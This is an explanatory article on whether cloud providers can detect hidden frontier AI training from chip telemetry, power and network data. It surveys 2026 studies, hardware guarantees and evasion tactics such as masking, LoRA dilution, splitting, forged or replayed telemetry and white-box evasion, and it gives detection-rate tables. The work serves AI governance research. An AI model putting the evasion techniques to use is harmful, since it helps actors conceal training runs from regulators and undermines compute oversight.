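# Can cloud providers detect frontier AI training when customers try to hide it?

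## What does workload classification try to detect, and who would want to hide from it?

Workload classification means using measurements to determine what kind of job a set of computer chips is running, without reading the customer's code or data. For AI governance, the categories that matter are training, which changes a model's parameters to improve its performance; inference, which runs a finished model to produce outputs; and non-AI work, such as weather simulation or video rendering. The measurements include the power a chip draws, its temperature, the memory it uses and the traffic between machines. Many of these readings are telemetry, which chips and servers report about themselves.

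Governments care about the distinction because several laws attach duties to AI models trained with more than a set amount of computation. Many developers rent their chips from cloud companies (providers), so a provider could notice a frontier training run, meaning one near the largest scale of its time, even if the customer never mentions it. It is much less clear whether the provider would notice a run the customer was trying to hide. Most experiments on that question date from 2026.

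### What training does to the chips

Training adjusts a model's parameters in a long series of small steps. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (Gargiulo and Kulp, 2026) divides each step into three phases. In the forward pass, the chips run a batch of text through the model to get its predictions. In the backward pass, they compute gradients, which show how a small change to each parameter would have made the predictions less wrong. In the optimizer update, they apply the changes before starting the next batch.

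The phases load a chip differently. The backward pass takes about twice as much arithmetic as the forward pass, so training on a passage takes roughly three times as much as running the model over it. A common rule of thumb for the total is six operations per parameter for every token (a word or part of a word). The optimizer update does little arithmetic but reads and writes a lot of memory, so it draws less power than the rest of the step. Gargiulo and Kulp found that this low-power interval, more than anything else, makes training recognisable in a chip's power draw.

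A frontier training run needs thousands of chips working on the same model. In the simplest arrangement, each chip or group of chips holds a full copy of the model and processes its own share of the batch. The copies must stay identical, so after every backward pass the chips add up their gradients across the whole cluster before updating the model. When a model is too big for one chip, developers also split it across several chips, which then exchange intermediate results during the forward and backward passes.

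Because the chips wait for one another, every step goes at the pace of the slowest chip, and the cluster alternates between computing and communicating about once a second, according to Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*. The cluster's power draw rises and falls with this cycle. Network traffic follows the same cycle, and a provider that owns the network can see it. Outside observers cannot, because gradient traffic stays on the cluster's internal network, according to *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of ways to enforce international AI agreements.

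Inference uses only forward passes, so there are no gradients to add up or parameters to update. The server first reads the user's whole prompt in one burst (prefill), then generates the answer one token at a time (decode). Prefill is brief, heavy in arithmetic and draws more power than decode. Requests arrive whenever users send them, and modern serving software adds and removes requests at every step, so the power draw fluctuates irregularly. During prefill, however, a chip does much the same work as it would in the forward pass that begins a training step, so a classifier has to distinguish the two by what happens next.

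### How big is a frontier run?

Regulators measure the size of a training run in FLOP, the total number of arithmetic operations it performs. US Executive Order 14110, in force from October 2023 until it was rescinded in January 2025, required developers to report training runs above 10^26 FLOP to the federal government. The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses systemic risk, and it imposes extra duties on the model's developer.

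State laws now use the American threshold, although the order itself is no longer in force. California, New York and Illinois all define a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, according to KPMG's *State AI Safety Laws* (2026). California's law took effect in January 2026, and the other two take effect on 1 January 2027. New York adopted this definition only in March 2026, when the governor signed an amendment, according to IAPP's *The new frontier*.

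To see what 10^26 means in hardware, multiply four things. The European guidelines on the AI Act do it this way, and *Thomson* (2026), a technical report on a family of language models, writes their formula as

C = N · L · H · U

where N is the number of chips, L the length of the run in seconds, H the peak speed of one chip and U the average share of that peak which the run achieves. NVIDIA's H100, a standard data-centre chip of the early 2020s, peaks at about 10^15 FLOP per second in the number format that developers commonly use for training. Ninety days is about 7.8 million seconds. So 32,000 such chips at 40% utilisation perform

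32,000 × 7.8 million × 10^15 × 0.4 ≈ 10^26 FLOP.

The same cluster passes the European threshold in nine days. Such estimates depend on their assumptions. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) puts the requirement at around 60,000 H100s for 90 days at 34% utilisation, which would overshoot 10^26 by more than half at the peak speed used above. Newer, faster chips reduce the number needed. But either estimate requires tens of thousands of H100s for about three months, and a customer renting that many would be doing so deliberately.

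### Why counting chips is not enough

The idea of enlisting cloud companies came from banking. Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, proposed that providers verify who is renting large amounts of computing power, much as banks verify who is opening an account. Heim, Fist and colleagues then described the provider as an intermediary between developers and regulators, one that could secure its facilities, keep records, verify what customers declare and, in some cases, cut off those who break the rules. (Whether any law makes a provider do this is a separate matter.)

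A provider already knows from its billing records how many chips each customer rents and for how long. That puts an upper limit on the size of any run the customer could have carried out. Heim and colleagues call this estimate compute accounting. It is a useful filter because very few customers rent enough hardware to warrant closer examination.

It can't show what those few are doing, though. A company serving a popular chatbot may keep 32,000 chips busy for 90 days without training anything, and another may use as many for a hundred small experiments, none of which comes near a threshold. Classification has to determine how much of the customer's computation was training and whether that training belonged to one run.

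Heim and colleagues judged this likely to be feasible for large training runs, using data that providers mostly collect already. They acknowledged a weakness in the research behind that judgement. Its examples came mostly from jobs that researchers ran themselves, on a small range of hardware and with no reason to disguise them. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues, 2025) therefore listed robustness to "adversarial gaming" as an open challenge. The term covers customers who add noise to their use of the hardware, or who split a job among several accounts, providers or clusters.

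### Who is hiding, and from whom?

Heim and colleagues mention financial, criminal and political motives for hiding a training run, and expect them to grow as frontier models become more lucrative and more useful to criminals. Writing in 2023, Egan and Heim were worried about organisations that US export controls bar from buying advanced chips but that could, at the time, use the same chips remotely through the cloud. In a more ordinary case, a developer that could lawfully train a model might hide the run to avoid reporting it or to keep a competitor from learning about it.

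Researchers have tested their classifiers against two different kinds of evader, and readers can easily misread a result if they forget which one it concerns. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) describes both. One is the cloud customer, who controls only the software they run on rented machines. The provider controls the hardware, the host operating system and the hypervisor, which divides a machine among customers, so in principle it can take readings from a place the customer cannot reach.

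The data centre's operator may be the one hiding the workload, in this case from an outsider such as a regulator or a treaty inspector. Because the operator controls the entire software stack, it could invent telemetry, or record readings from a permitted job and replay them while a hidden one runs, and a better classifier would not help. Rahman and Tajdari assume tamper-resistant hardware that stops the operator from altering the readings. Gargiulo and Kulp instead clamp an inspector-owned current probe around a chip's power cables. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, uses the same kind of probe, while Kimpson, Baker and Graham meter the power supply of the whole facility and place no restrictions on what the operator does behind the meter. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (2026) assumes that neither the host computer nor the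 chip can be trusted, and tries to infer activity from how a chip performs on set computational tasks.

The two roles can merge in practice, because several leading AI companies own data centres or have close partnerships with the firms that do. Heim and colleagues warn that a developer and provider may collude when they are effectively the same entity. The provider is then an operator in the sense above.

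Rahman and Tajdari think that evasion strategies carry over "reasonably well" from one evader to the other, because both face the same physical constraint that the backward pass has to happen somewhere and uses energy. That seems right for the strategies, but I would be more careful about assuming that detection rates carry over, for reasons that have little to do with physics.

 

A detection rate measured on honest telemetry applies to customers, but not to an operator who can forge the readings. A method that withstands an operator should also withstand a customer, who has fewer powers, but only if the provider installs the same instruments. For Gargiulo and Kulp's method, that means a probe on the chip's power cables that samples ten million times a second.

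In Kimpson's study, the operator has declared that a chip will only serve a model or sit idle, so any training is a violation. A cloud provider, by contrast, hosts many customers whose lawful work includes training, and it has to pick out the one run that is too large and undeclared. A classifier would therefore likely have a higher false-alarm rate in a commercial cloud than the operator studies report. To evade detection, an operator can change settings and equipment that a customer has no access to, while a customer can move part of the job to a competing provider.

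### Disguising, reshaping and splitting

Evasion strategies fall into three broad kinds, according to what the evader changes.

Disguising training means adding other activity around it without changing the training itself. Seferis and Fist call this masking in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible* (2026). Their example is fake internet traffic that makes a training job look like a service answering requests from the public. Rahman and Tajdari tested jobs that imitated cryptocurrency mining. An evader can also dilute training by mixing it with real inference, so that training makes up a smaller share of what the provider observes. The extra work occupies chips that could otherwise be used for training.

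Reshaping alters the training itself. An evader may slow it down, vary the timing or size of the steps, or spread out the optimizer update so that it no longer stands out. The evader can also use LoRA (low-rank adaptation), a form of fine-tuning that takes less compute and leaves a shorter trace because it updates only a small set of added parameters. LoRA limits what the model can learn, a serious drawback for anyone trying to build a frontier model from scratch.

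Splitting divides a run among accounts, providers or sites so that no single observer sees all of it. Seferis and Fist use the term "compute structuring" for the wider practice of splitting or modifying jobs to avoid regulation, after the practice of breaking up bank deposits to stay below a reporting limit. Even if a classifier correctly labels every piece as training, nobody sees a run that crosses the threshold.

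An evader can combine these strategies. Both Rahman and Tajdari's classifier and Gargiulo and Kulp's did worse on LoRA diluted with inference than on any other strategy tested against them. Disguise also makes it easier to hide a run by splitting it, because providers must recognise each piece as training before they can add the pieces up. Rahman and Tajdari argue that this defence fails if customers can disguise the training on individual hosts.

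### What would count as robust?

A classifier's robustness depends on how often it detects evasion methods it wasn't trained on, how often it wrongly flags permitted work, and how much extra the evader has to pay. A single accuracy figure is not much use for judging all three.

The detection rate is the share of real training that the classifier flags. It matters a lot whether the classifier was trained on examples of the evasion strategy being used. Rahman and Tajdari's classifier reached 100% on every group of strategies once it had been trained on examples of them, which is reassuring for known strategies but doesn't show how well it would detect new ones. They therefore also trained it on all strategies but one and tested it on the one left out, the held-out strategy. This is closer to what a provider faces when a customer invents a new strategy, although the same researchers devised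 both the held-out strategy and the others.

Studies also differ in whether they score classifiers on short windows of time or on whole runs. A classifier that flags only one window in four might still catch nearly every run that lasts for months, if its misses are scattered. But if a single evasion technique causes all the misses, monitoring the run for longer may not help.

The false-alarm rate is the share of permitted work that the classifier wrongly flags as training. When hidden training is rare, even a low rate can produce more false alarms than real detections. Suppose a provider has 1,000 large jobs doing permitted work and one hidden training run, and its classifier catches 95% of training with a 5% false-alarm rate. It will flag about 50 permitted jobs and probably the hidden run. Heim and colleagues thought that even a 5% error rate might be prohibitively high, given the consequences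 of reporting a customer to a regulator. Frequent checks add to the number of false alarms. At a 1% false-alarm rate per five-minute window, a cluster doing only permitted work sets off about three alarms a day, unless the monitor waits for several suspicious windows before raising one.

The classifier produces a score, and whoever sets the cut-off can raise the detection rate by accepting more false alarms, or lower the false-alarm rate by missing more cases. A detection rate therefore means very little without its false-alarm rate. Rahman and Tajdari expect a regulator looking for covert training to accept more false alarms than a provider, which would set a higher cut-off to avoid bothering paying customers.

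The third quantity is how much less efficient evasion makes training. Gargiulo and Kulp measure it as lost throughput, the drop in training tokens processed per second relative to ordinary full training of the same model. If evasion cuts throughput by a fraction p, the run needs 1/(1 − p) times as many chip-hours. At p = 0.5, the example cluster needs 180 days instead of 90, or 64,000 chips instead of 32,000; at p = 0.7, it needs 300 days. Some strategies keep the chips fully busy but make the model learn less from each operation. Lost throughput doesn't reflect this, so Kimpson, Baker and Graham measure how much more computation the evader needs to reach the same model performance.

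Seferis and Fist judge a detection method by how much it slows an evader down. A typical frontier run lasts about 100 days, and they assume that no developer would accept one longer than about 18 months. They treat a method as effectively safe if it pushes an evader to three years or more, because the frontier will have moved on by then. By that standard, a classifier can miss some evasion and still do its job, if the evasion it misses is slow enough. Deterrence through cost is weakest against an evader who doesn't mind the expense. Doubling the cost of a run might put off a company with competitors to worry about, but it would matter less to a government that wanted the model badly enough.

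## What can a cloud provider measure, and can a customer falsify it?

A provider's evidence about a customer ranges from the invoice to readings from inside individual chips. More detailed readings usually reveal more about the job, but they also intrude more on the customer and are more likely to pass through software the customer controls.

A customer can mislead the provider by forging hardware readings, or by changing the job so that accurate readings look harmless. Secure hardware can prevent forgery, but it can't stop a customer from changing the job.

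### Why training leaves physical traces

Most of the arithmetic in a language model is matrix multiplication. In the forward pass, each layer multiplies its input by a matrix of parameters. In the backward pass, the chip does two multiplications of the same size for that layer. One produces the gradients for the parameters, which the optimizer needs, and the other produces the gradients for the layer's input, which the chip uses to continue the calculation in the layer before. That is why the backward pass takes about twice as much arithmetic. (Each parameter accounts for one multiplication and one addition per token in the forward pass and four operations in the backward pass, which gives the six in the rule of thumb.)

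This arithmetic takes power. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, start from a standard formula for the power a chip draws:

P = αCV²f + P_stat

Here f is the clock frequency, V is the supply voltage, C is the total capacitance of the chip's logic, and α is the share of that capacitance that switches each cycle. P_stat is the power the chip draws even when it computes nothing. Large matrix multiplications keep much of the logic switching, so α is high.

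During the optimizer update, α drops. Adam, a widely used optimizer, reads and writes several stored numbers for every parameter but performs only about a dozen operations on them, less than one per byte moved. An H100 can do roughly 300 operations in the time it takes to fetch one byte from its memory, so memory bandwidth limits the speed of the update and most of the arithmetic units are idle.

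These dips in power are visible across the cluster because the chips are synchronised. If thousands of chips ran unrelated jobs, their dips would come at different times and largely average out. The bursts of network traffic that accompany the dips are large. A model with 100 billion parameters has 200 gigabytes of gradients to combine at every step, at two bytes per gradient. The regularity of the bursts is better evidence of training than the volume of traffic, because a large model split across several chips also generates heavy internal traffic during inference.

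Rahman and Tajdari put more weight on total energy, because an evader can only move the extra energy use around or train less. They are right about the physics, but total energy helps a provider only if it knows how many tokens the customer processed. A chip reading users' prompts could use about as much energy as a chip that is training if it processes three times as many tokens.

The energy an operation uses also varies with the number format, the values the chip is multiplying, the voltage and where the data are stored, and whoever runs the job can influence all of these. Kimpson and colleagues cite measurements from an older manufacturing process in which one operation or on-chip memory access used between 0.03 and 100 picojoules. Total energy alone is therefore a poor guide to how much computation took place, and a worse one to what kind it was.

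### From the invoice to the inside of the chip

The coarsest evidence is the customer's order and bill. Some rentals are billed by the second, according to Heim and colleagues, who examined providers' privacy policies and interviewed six commercial providers between October 2023 and February 2024. The order also shows whether a fast internal network connects the chips. Someone who rents tens of thousands of connected chips is much more likely than most other customers to be planning a large training run.

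Using these records for oversight costs almost nothing and reveals nothing about the customer's code. A customer may give a false name, but Heim and colleagues thought falsifying the usage record would be very difficult or impossible.

Providers measure a cluster's power consumption and the traffic between its machines to keep the service running properly. Heim and colleagues expected frontier training to combine several signs: chips working at a fairly constant rate, communication patterns that match how the developer has divided up the model, and little traffic to the internet. The provider owns the switches and power meters, so a customer would find it hard to alter their readings. The customer could still change the actual traffic and power draw, but would probably lose some performance.

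Network switches also miss part of the traffic. Chips in the same server, or in the same rack in NVIDIA's recent NVL72 systems, exchange data over NVLink, a direct connection that bypasses the ordinary network. A switch or network card also has information only about the devices directly connected to it, according to *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025). The provider therefore has to combine readings from many switches and cards to work out which machines belong to the same job.

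Telemetry from individual chips fills some of these gaps. Rahman and Tajdari used nine readings from NVML, NVIDIA's standard management software:

- how busy the chip and its memory are, and how much memory is in use
- power draw and temperature
- the clock speeds of the processor and the memory
- the data entering and leaving over PCIe, the link to the host computer

Taking each reading once a second did not measurably slow the job. The readings contain no code, training data or model parameters. When Heim and colleagues did their interviews, some providers already collected chip-level readings, and the rest could have done so with existing tools. However, Heim and colleagues warned that even this kind of metadata could expose details of a customer's data.

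One reading a second is also too coarse to trace a training step that takes about a second, so a classifier has to work from averages and slower changes. The next section covers how well that works against disguised training. NVIDIA's data-centre monitoring software can supply further readings, including traffic over NVLink and the activity of the tensor cores, which specialise in matrix multiplication.

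### What a profiler adds, and what it costs

Performance counters in each chip record events such as instructions executed and bytes read from memory. Programmers read them with a profiler, a tool for finding out why code runs slowly. *Wave* (Xu, Gong and colleagues, 2026) used such counters to check claims about the size of the model that a cloud service was running. The counts for each matrix multiplication vary with the model's dimensions, so a provider could use them to learn about an architecture that the customer regards as a trade secret.

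Rahman and Tajdari cite a runtime overhead of 1,200 to 5,300% for Wave, meaning that a job takes 13 to 54 times as long. At the lower figure, a 90-day training run under continuous profiling would take more than three years. According to its code repository, sept-usc's *Wave*, Wave relies on Nsight Compute, NVIDIA's tool for analysing individual pieces of GPU code. Its overhead tests measured inference on three GPU models, so the slowdown for training could be different.

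Nsight Compute itself causes most of this slowdown. A chip can count only a few kinds of event at once, so the tool typically runs the same piece of code several times to collect a full set. Occasional checks would take less time. At the higher figure, profiling one minute's worth of work each day would take 54 minutes, or about 4% of the day. But in a synchronised training run the other chips have to wait for the slowest, so profiling a single chip could stall thousands. The profiler also has to attach to the customer's program, and the customer would know when a check was under way.

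### Measurements from outside the chip

A provider can measure a chip's physical effects from outside instead of relying on the chip's own reporting. Kimpson and colleagues list power meters on the supply cable, and antennas, microphones and thermal cameras beside the rack. Operators could add these sensors to existing data centres. The readings never pass through the monitored chip or its software, so a customer can't forge them without access to the building.

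A customer can change what the provider's power meters record, because it chooses the work and often the settings that determine energy use. Many different jobs can produce the same power trace, and Kimpson and colleagues conclude that power measurements alone put only weak limits on what computation a customer could be hiding.

External sensors can be more intrusive than they look. Researchers have recovered details of a neural network's architecture from the magnetic field around a GPU's power cable. A meter that records one average per minute would reveal far less, but it would also miss the timing of individual training steps.

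*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (2026) proposes taps on every data-carrying wire between a data centre and the outside world. The taps compute hashes, short codes that change if anyone alters the data. An auditor could later ask for the original data, check it against the hash and have a secure facility examine it for violations. This is meant to stop an operator from smuggling out the results of an undeclared job. The taps sit at the cluster's boundary, so they don't record the gradients exchanged inside it.

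### Who controls the readings?

What a provider can measure, and whether a customer can falsify it, depends on how the customer rents the machine. In a virtual machine, the customer runs its own operating system on top of the provider's hypervisor, so the customer seems unable to alter the provider's telemetry.

For large AI jobs, providers commonly assign whole GPUs to a virtual machine and let it use them directly. NVIDIA's driver, which supplies NVML readings, then runs inside the customer's virtual machine, and a customer with full control of that machine could falsify the readings. A monitoring program that the provider installs there has the same weakness. To get telemetry it can trust, the provider needs a way to reach the chip that doesn't go through the virtual machine.

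A provider could take measurements from the server's management controller, a small separate computer that monitors the hardware and can restart the machine. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) notes that the controller can already read the board's power use and that in some recent servers it is a replaceable module. However, the data the chips are processing don't normally pass through the controller, which makes it easier for an attacker to feed it false readings about the workload.

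The network card is a better place to measure, because data moving between servers has to go through it. Amazon already uses its own Nitro cards to help isolate virtual machines from one another. Some network cards can also read a GPU's memory directly. Reading it would give a provider much more information than it needs to recognise training, and few customers would accept that.

A customer who rents a bare-metal server gets the entire machine, with no hypervisor underneath, and controls the host operating system. This gives the customer much the same software powers as a data-centre operator. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance*, by Monfared and colleagues, warns that someone with those powers can reset, forge or suppress a GPU's counters. The provider still controls the power supply and network switches. It can also keep control of the management controller and network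 card if the customer cannot install its own firmware (the low-level code that runs a device) on them.

A bare-metal customer still lacks the operator's physical access, so it cannot open the server, move a sensor or interfere with the voltage unless someone at the data centre helps. The provider's safest course with these rentals is to compare the power the chips report with the power the rack draws. Rahman and Tajdari made a similar check on a small scale, comparing a desktop GPU's reported power with a smart plug's readings for 49 jobs. Small discrepancies would be harder to notice if the meters covered thousands of chips, but a customer could not easily pass off weeks of heavy computation as idle time.

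### What confidential computing hides

Confidential computing protects a customer's code and data from the company that owns the machine. The processor runs the job in a trusted execution environment, an isolated area whose contents the host software cannot read or change. Heim and colleagues (2024) described this as a possible way for customers to prove facts about their work without revealing the rest.

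In April 2025, Petrie and Aarne described NVIDIA's confidential computing as an early release limited to a single server. O'Gara and colleagues noted that the H100 could encrypt PCIe traffic, but that connecting several GPUs securely would probably require encryption hardware for NVLink too. By August 2026, *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) described protection that covered the host processor, PCIe, GPU memory and NVLink. With the right software and settings, confidential inference on these chips ran almost as fast as ordinary inference.

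This prevents the provider from settling a doubtful case by inspecting the customer's memory. It interferes much less with workload classification, which isn't meant to read the contents. Encryption hides what a message contains, but the message's size and timing can remain visible on the network, and the chip still draws power. According to Monfared and colleagues, NVIDIA excludes advanced physical and side-channel attacks from the protections of its confidential mode. A side channel is a physical effect, such as power use or timing, that leaks information about a computation. This exclusion is a gap for customers worried about secrets, but it also leaves the provider with some of the evidence it needs.

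Confidential computing could also help the provider. A chip can use a secret key to sign a record of the software loaded into the protected environment, and an auditor can check the signature. Petrie and Aarne mention two companies, Mithril Security and EQTY Lab, that were developing such records for training. The record shows that a certain program ran, but the customer could still run another program elsewhere without a record. The provider would therefore have to require signed records for every large job.

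Researchers have repeatedly broken trusted execution environments. Monfared and colleagues list attacks on Intel's and AMD's versions and inexpensive attacks on NVIDIA's. O'Gara and colleagues point out that manufacturers did not design today's versions to resist an untrusted owner with unsupervised access to the hardware. Physical access is a bigger problem for treaty inspectors than for cloud providers, whose customers are normally hundreds of miles from the machine. But some of the attacks need only software, and a provider would have to keep patching against those.

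### What would make the telemetry trustworthy?

Rahman and Tajdari say their method needs three hardware guarantees to work against someone who controls all the software. First, the monitor has to read the counters by a route that this person cannot tamper with. Second, the readings have to travel over a channel that exposes forgeries. Third, the monitoring software, including the classifier, has to be genuine, since a substitute could label everything as inference.

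O'Gara and colleagues propose secure meters to protect the readings at their source. Existing performance counters count arithmetic operations, memory accesses and data moving between chips, but a user can reset them. A secure meter would count similar things but could be reset only in approved circumstances, such as when a regulator renews a licence.

Digital signatures can protect the readings in transit. Before any measurements begin, the chip generates a pair of keys, keeps the private one and shares the public one with the verifier. It signs each set of readings with the private key, and the verifier uses the public key to check that they came from that chip and haven't been changed. The verifier also sends a fresh random number that the chip has to include in each signed message, so that an evader can't replay old readings from a permitted job. However, if someone has corrupted the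 meter, the chip will sign incorrect readings and they will still pass the verifier's check.

Secure boot helps protect the monitoring software from tampering. When a device starts, it checks its firmware's signature and runs the firmware only if the manufacturer or another authorised party signed it. Many devices already do this. An attacker with physical access can sometimes defeat the check by disturbing the voltage at exactly the right moment, so high-security designs also need protection against that.

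A provider monitoring its own customers can supply two of these three guarantees itself. It can run the classifier on its own servers, where the customer can't replace it, and send the readings over its own management network. It mainly lacks the first guarantee, a way to read the chip that doesn't depend on the customer's driver. An inspector monitoring a data centre's operator needs all three, along with protection against physical tampering.

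### How close are these guarantees?

Many of the parts needed for a trustworthy AI chip monitor exist, but nobody has assembled them. Kimpson and colleagues wrote in November 2026 that verified monitoring firmware and tamper-resistant ways of reading the counters "do not yet exist".

Petrie and Aarne compare four ways to do this. Software in a trusted execution environment would be the quickest to deploy, but it probably wouldn't be secure against a sophisticated opponent with physical access. New firmware could use processors already on the chip. NVIDIA reportedly puts 10 to 40 small general-purpose cores on each GPU, and some of them can access the entire chip. An outside company couldn't install such firmware alone, because the device accepts only code signed by its manufacturer. Auditors might also struggle to confirm what the firmware does on a proprietary chip.

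A third approach is to add hardware to existing machines, for example by replacing the network card with one that also checks the workload. This avoids waiting for new chips, but an attacker may find it easier to disconnect an added part than one inside the processor. Building the monitor into the chip offers the best security but takes the longest. Petrie and Aarne estimate that adding it to all leading designs would take one to four years, and that older chips would remain useful for frontier development for another 2.7 to 3.9 years. The new chips would therefore displace the old ones 3.7 to 7.9 years after a manufacturer starts work. If one had started in December 2026, that would be between mid-2030 and late 2034.

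Those dates depend on the manufacturer wanting to cooperate. Customers would also have to accept the result, and Petrie and Aarne guess that they might tolerate an extra 1 to 2% in costs in ordinary circumstances, or 5% if regulations required it. Tamper-proof enclosures are particularly difficult because they have to let out the hundreds of watts of heat that AI chips give off without letting an attacker in, and technicians need to replace parts that fail. O'Gara and colleagues warn that even rare false alarms from the enclosures could interrupt training in a cluster of thousands of chips.

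### Testing a chip that nobody trusts

Monfared and colleagues looked for signals that would still be reliable without any of these guarantees, even if an evader had modified both the host computer and the GPU. The verifier sends the GPU a task and measures how long it takes to return a correct answer. If the GPU is busy with something else, the answer should arrive late.

The researchers tried tasks that load different parts of the chip. One is a puzzle that the GPU can solve only by trying many candidate answers in parallel, using a lot of memory. Another is a large matrix multiplication, which occupies the tensor cores. A third is a set of long calculations in which each step depends on the one before, so adding processors doesn't make a calculation finish sooner. When the researchers ran a small language model alongside the puzzle on a T4, an older NVIDIA GPU, the GPU took moderately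 longer to solve the puzzle. A larger model, which used about 9 gigabytes of memory, slowed it further.

These three tasks have to run continuously to be useful, so they consume power and compete with the customer's own work. In the fourth test, the verifier fills part of the GPU's memory with random data and later, at an unpredictable moment, requests a calculation that needs the data. If someone has moved the data out of the GPU to make room for another job, the chip has to fetch it over the slower PCIe link and the answer comes late. This test uses little energy between requests, but it permanently occupies memory that the customer could otherwise use.

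An evader might send the tasks to a different GPU and leave the monitored one free. To make this harder, Monfared and colleagues use small rounding differences that are characteristic of each GPU model. These differences can expose a substitute of another model, but not a second chip of the same model. They describe their measurements as "heuristic indicators" of use and do not present them as proof.

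A late answer also shows only that the chip or its memory is busy. The competing jobs in the T4 experiment were inference, and a verifier could not tell from the delay alone whether a chip was running inference or training. The method therefore suits chips that are supposed to be idle better than those in a commercial cloud, where customers pay to keep them busy.

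## Can telemetry from the chips catch disguised training?

Researchers were classifying workloads from telemetry before anyone proposed it for AI governance. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *The MIT Supercloud Workload Classification Challenge*, wanted to help computing centres match jobs to suitable hardware. They ran 3,430 deep-learning jobs on a cluster at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and recorded seven readings from each GPU, such as power draw and memory use. They invited others to identify, from about a minute of data, which of 26 neural-network designs each job was using. Their own best classifier was right 93% of the time. Weiss, McDonald and colleagues (2022), in *An Evaluation of Low Overhead Time Series Preprocessing Techniques*, reached 95% by summarising each whole recording instead of sampling one stretch of it.

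The readings evidently contain a lot of information, but this was an easier problem than a cloud provider's. Every job in the set was training, so the classifiers never had to distinguish training from inference, and nobody had tried to disguise the jobs. The 95% may also be slightly too high. A job on several GPUs produced several recordings, and Weiss and colleagues seem to have split their data by recording, so nearly identical recordings of one job could end up in both the classifiers' training data and the test data.

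In June 2026, Rahman and Tajdari presented a study much closer to the provider's problem. They built a classifier to recognise training, then tried to defeat it in five rounds, repairing it after each attempt.

### How the classifier works

The data come from 1,404 runs on nine NVIDIA GPU models, ranging from a laptop chip to the B200, a data-centre chip. Of these, 867 are training runs, 421 of which Rahman and Tajdari disguised. Another 352 are inference, mostly by language models. The remaining 185 are non-AI work, such as scientific simulation, cryptocurrency mining and video rendering, along with some recordings of idle chips. The runs took about 117 GPU-hours in total, an average of five minutes of GPU time each.

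For every run, they logged the nine standard readings described in the previous section once a second. Measuring only how much arithmetic a chip does for each byte it fetches from memory would be simpler, but it isn't enough to identify training, because other AI work can also do a lot of arithmetic per byte. When Rahman and Tajdari tried 286 configurations of non-training AI work on one GPU model, 101 fell within the range typical of training, including some that involved image recognition or reading long prompts.

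The classifier therefore measures how the readings change over time. It computes 166 statistics from a window of, say, 30 seconds. Some are averages and measures of spread. Others capture whether a reading tends to repeat after a few seconds, whether memory use is climbing, or how often the chip falls idle. These statistics go into a random forest, a collection of decision trees (here, 400). Each tree applies a series of yes-or-no tests to the statistics to classify the window, and the score is the share of trees that classify it as training. A simpler method, logistic regression, adds up the evidence from each statistic separately. It was right about 90% of the time, compared with 98% for the forest, so much of the useful evidence lies in combinations of readings.

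Rahman and Tajdari propose deploying a two-stage version. The first forest separates AI work from other jobs, and the second separates training from inference. The second forest isn't given the absolute levels of power, memory or clock speed, so it can't memorise how much power a particular chip draws, and a customer can't disguise training just by matching the power level of ordinary inference.

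### Familiar work on unfamiliar chips

With 30-second windows, the classifier was 98.2% accurate at separating training from everything else. It caught 98.9% of the training windows and wrongly flagged 3.06% of the others. Rahman and Tajdari divided the runs into five groups, trained the classifier on four and tested it on the fifth. They kept all the windows from each run in the same group, which avoids the overlap that may have improved the earlier MIT results.

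They also tested the classifier on each of the nine GPU models in turn after training it only on the other eight. It was 100% accurate on every model except the B200, for which they give 99.4% in one place and 99.8% in another. Varied training data is essential, since classifiers trained on a single consumer GPU often scored below 50% on data-centre chips, no better than guessing.

The classifier often did better on new chips than on new workloads running on familiar chips. On NVIDIA's RTX 4050 laptop GPU, it scored 100% after training only on data from other GPU models, but 95% after training on other workloads from the same GPU. This is probably because the other GPUs had run many of the same workloads. If so, new kinds of workloads are a bigger problem for providers than new generations of chips.

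False alarms on permitted work may also be concentrated in particular jobs. If the 3.06% false-alarm rate reflected errors scattered across all jobs, a permitted job would set off the classifier in about 88 of its 2,880 half-minute windows a day, while a training job would set it off almost continuously. A provider could then ignore isolated alarms. But lengthening the window from 15 seconds to two minutes barely improved the accuracy, which suggests that many errors come from jobs the classifier gets wrong however long it observes them.

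Kimpson found an extreme case of false alarms with a different sensor. Gargiulo and Kulp had published two random forests that classify work from the current a GPU draws, one trained only on ordinary jobs and the other on disguised training as well. Kimpson tested both on new recordings of a model reading prompts. The first forest wrongly flagged 2.4% of the windows, and the second flagged all of them. Differences in recording equipment may explain part of this, but adding disguised training to a classifier's examples can still make it flag honest customers. Rahman and Tajdari don't give separate false-alarm rates for their tests on new evasion strategies.

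### Five rounds of evasion

In each round, Rahman and Tajdari first devised new ways to hide training from the current classifier. Then they added the new runs to the classifier's training data and sometimes gave it new statistics. By the end they had 20 families of evasion strategy, some with several variants.

The early strategies mostly changed how hard the chip appeared to be working, how much memory it used, or how closely the workload resembled a non-AI job. In the third round, the evader started disguising training as inference, sometimes by mixing in real inference. Rahman and Tajdari responded with statistics on cumulative energy and on how power and memory use move together. The fourth round combined earlier strategies and added jobs spread over several GPUs. In the fifth, the evader could study the classifier itself (white-box evasion).

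The table gives two detection rates for each round. One is for the classifier before it was updated for the new strategies. The other is for the updated classifier, trained without the strategy being tested.

| Round | What the evader tried | Detected by the existing classifier | Detected by the updated classifier, strategy held out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Changing how busy the chip looks | 6–96% | 59–100% |
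| 2 | Using less memory, imitating non-AI work | 20–95% | 80–100% |
| 3 | Passing training off as inference | 48–57% | 87–100% |
| 4, one GPU | Combining earlier strategies | 83–100% | 98–100% |
| 4, several GPUs | Disguising a job shared between chips | 71–100% | 99.6–100% |
| 5 | White-box evasion | 6–100% | 43–87% |

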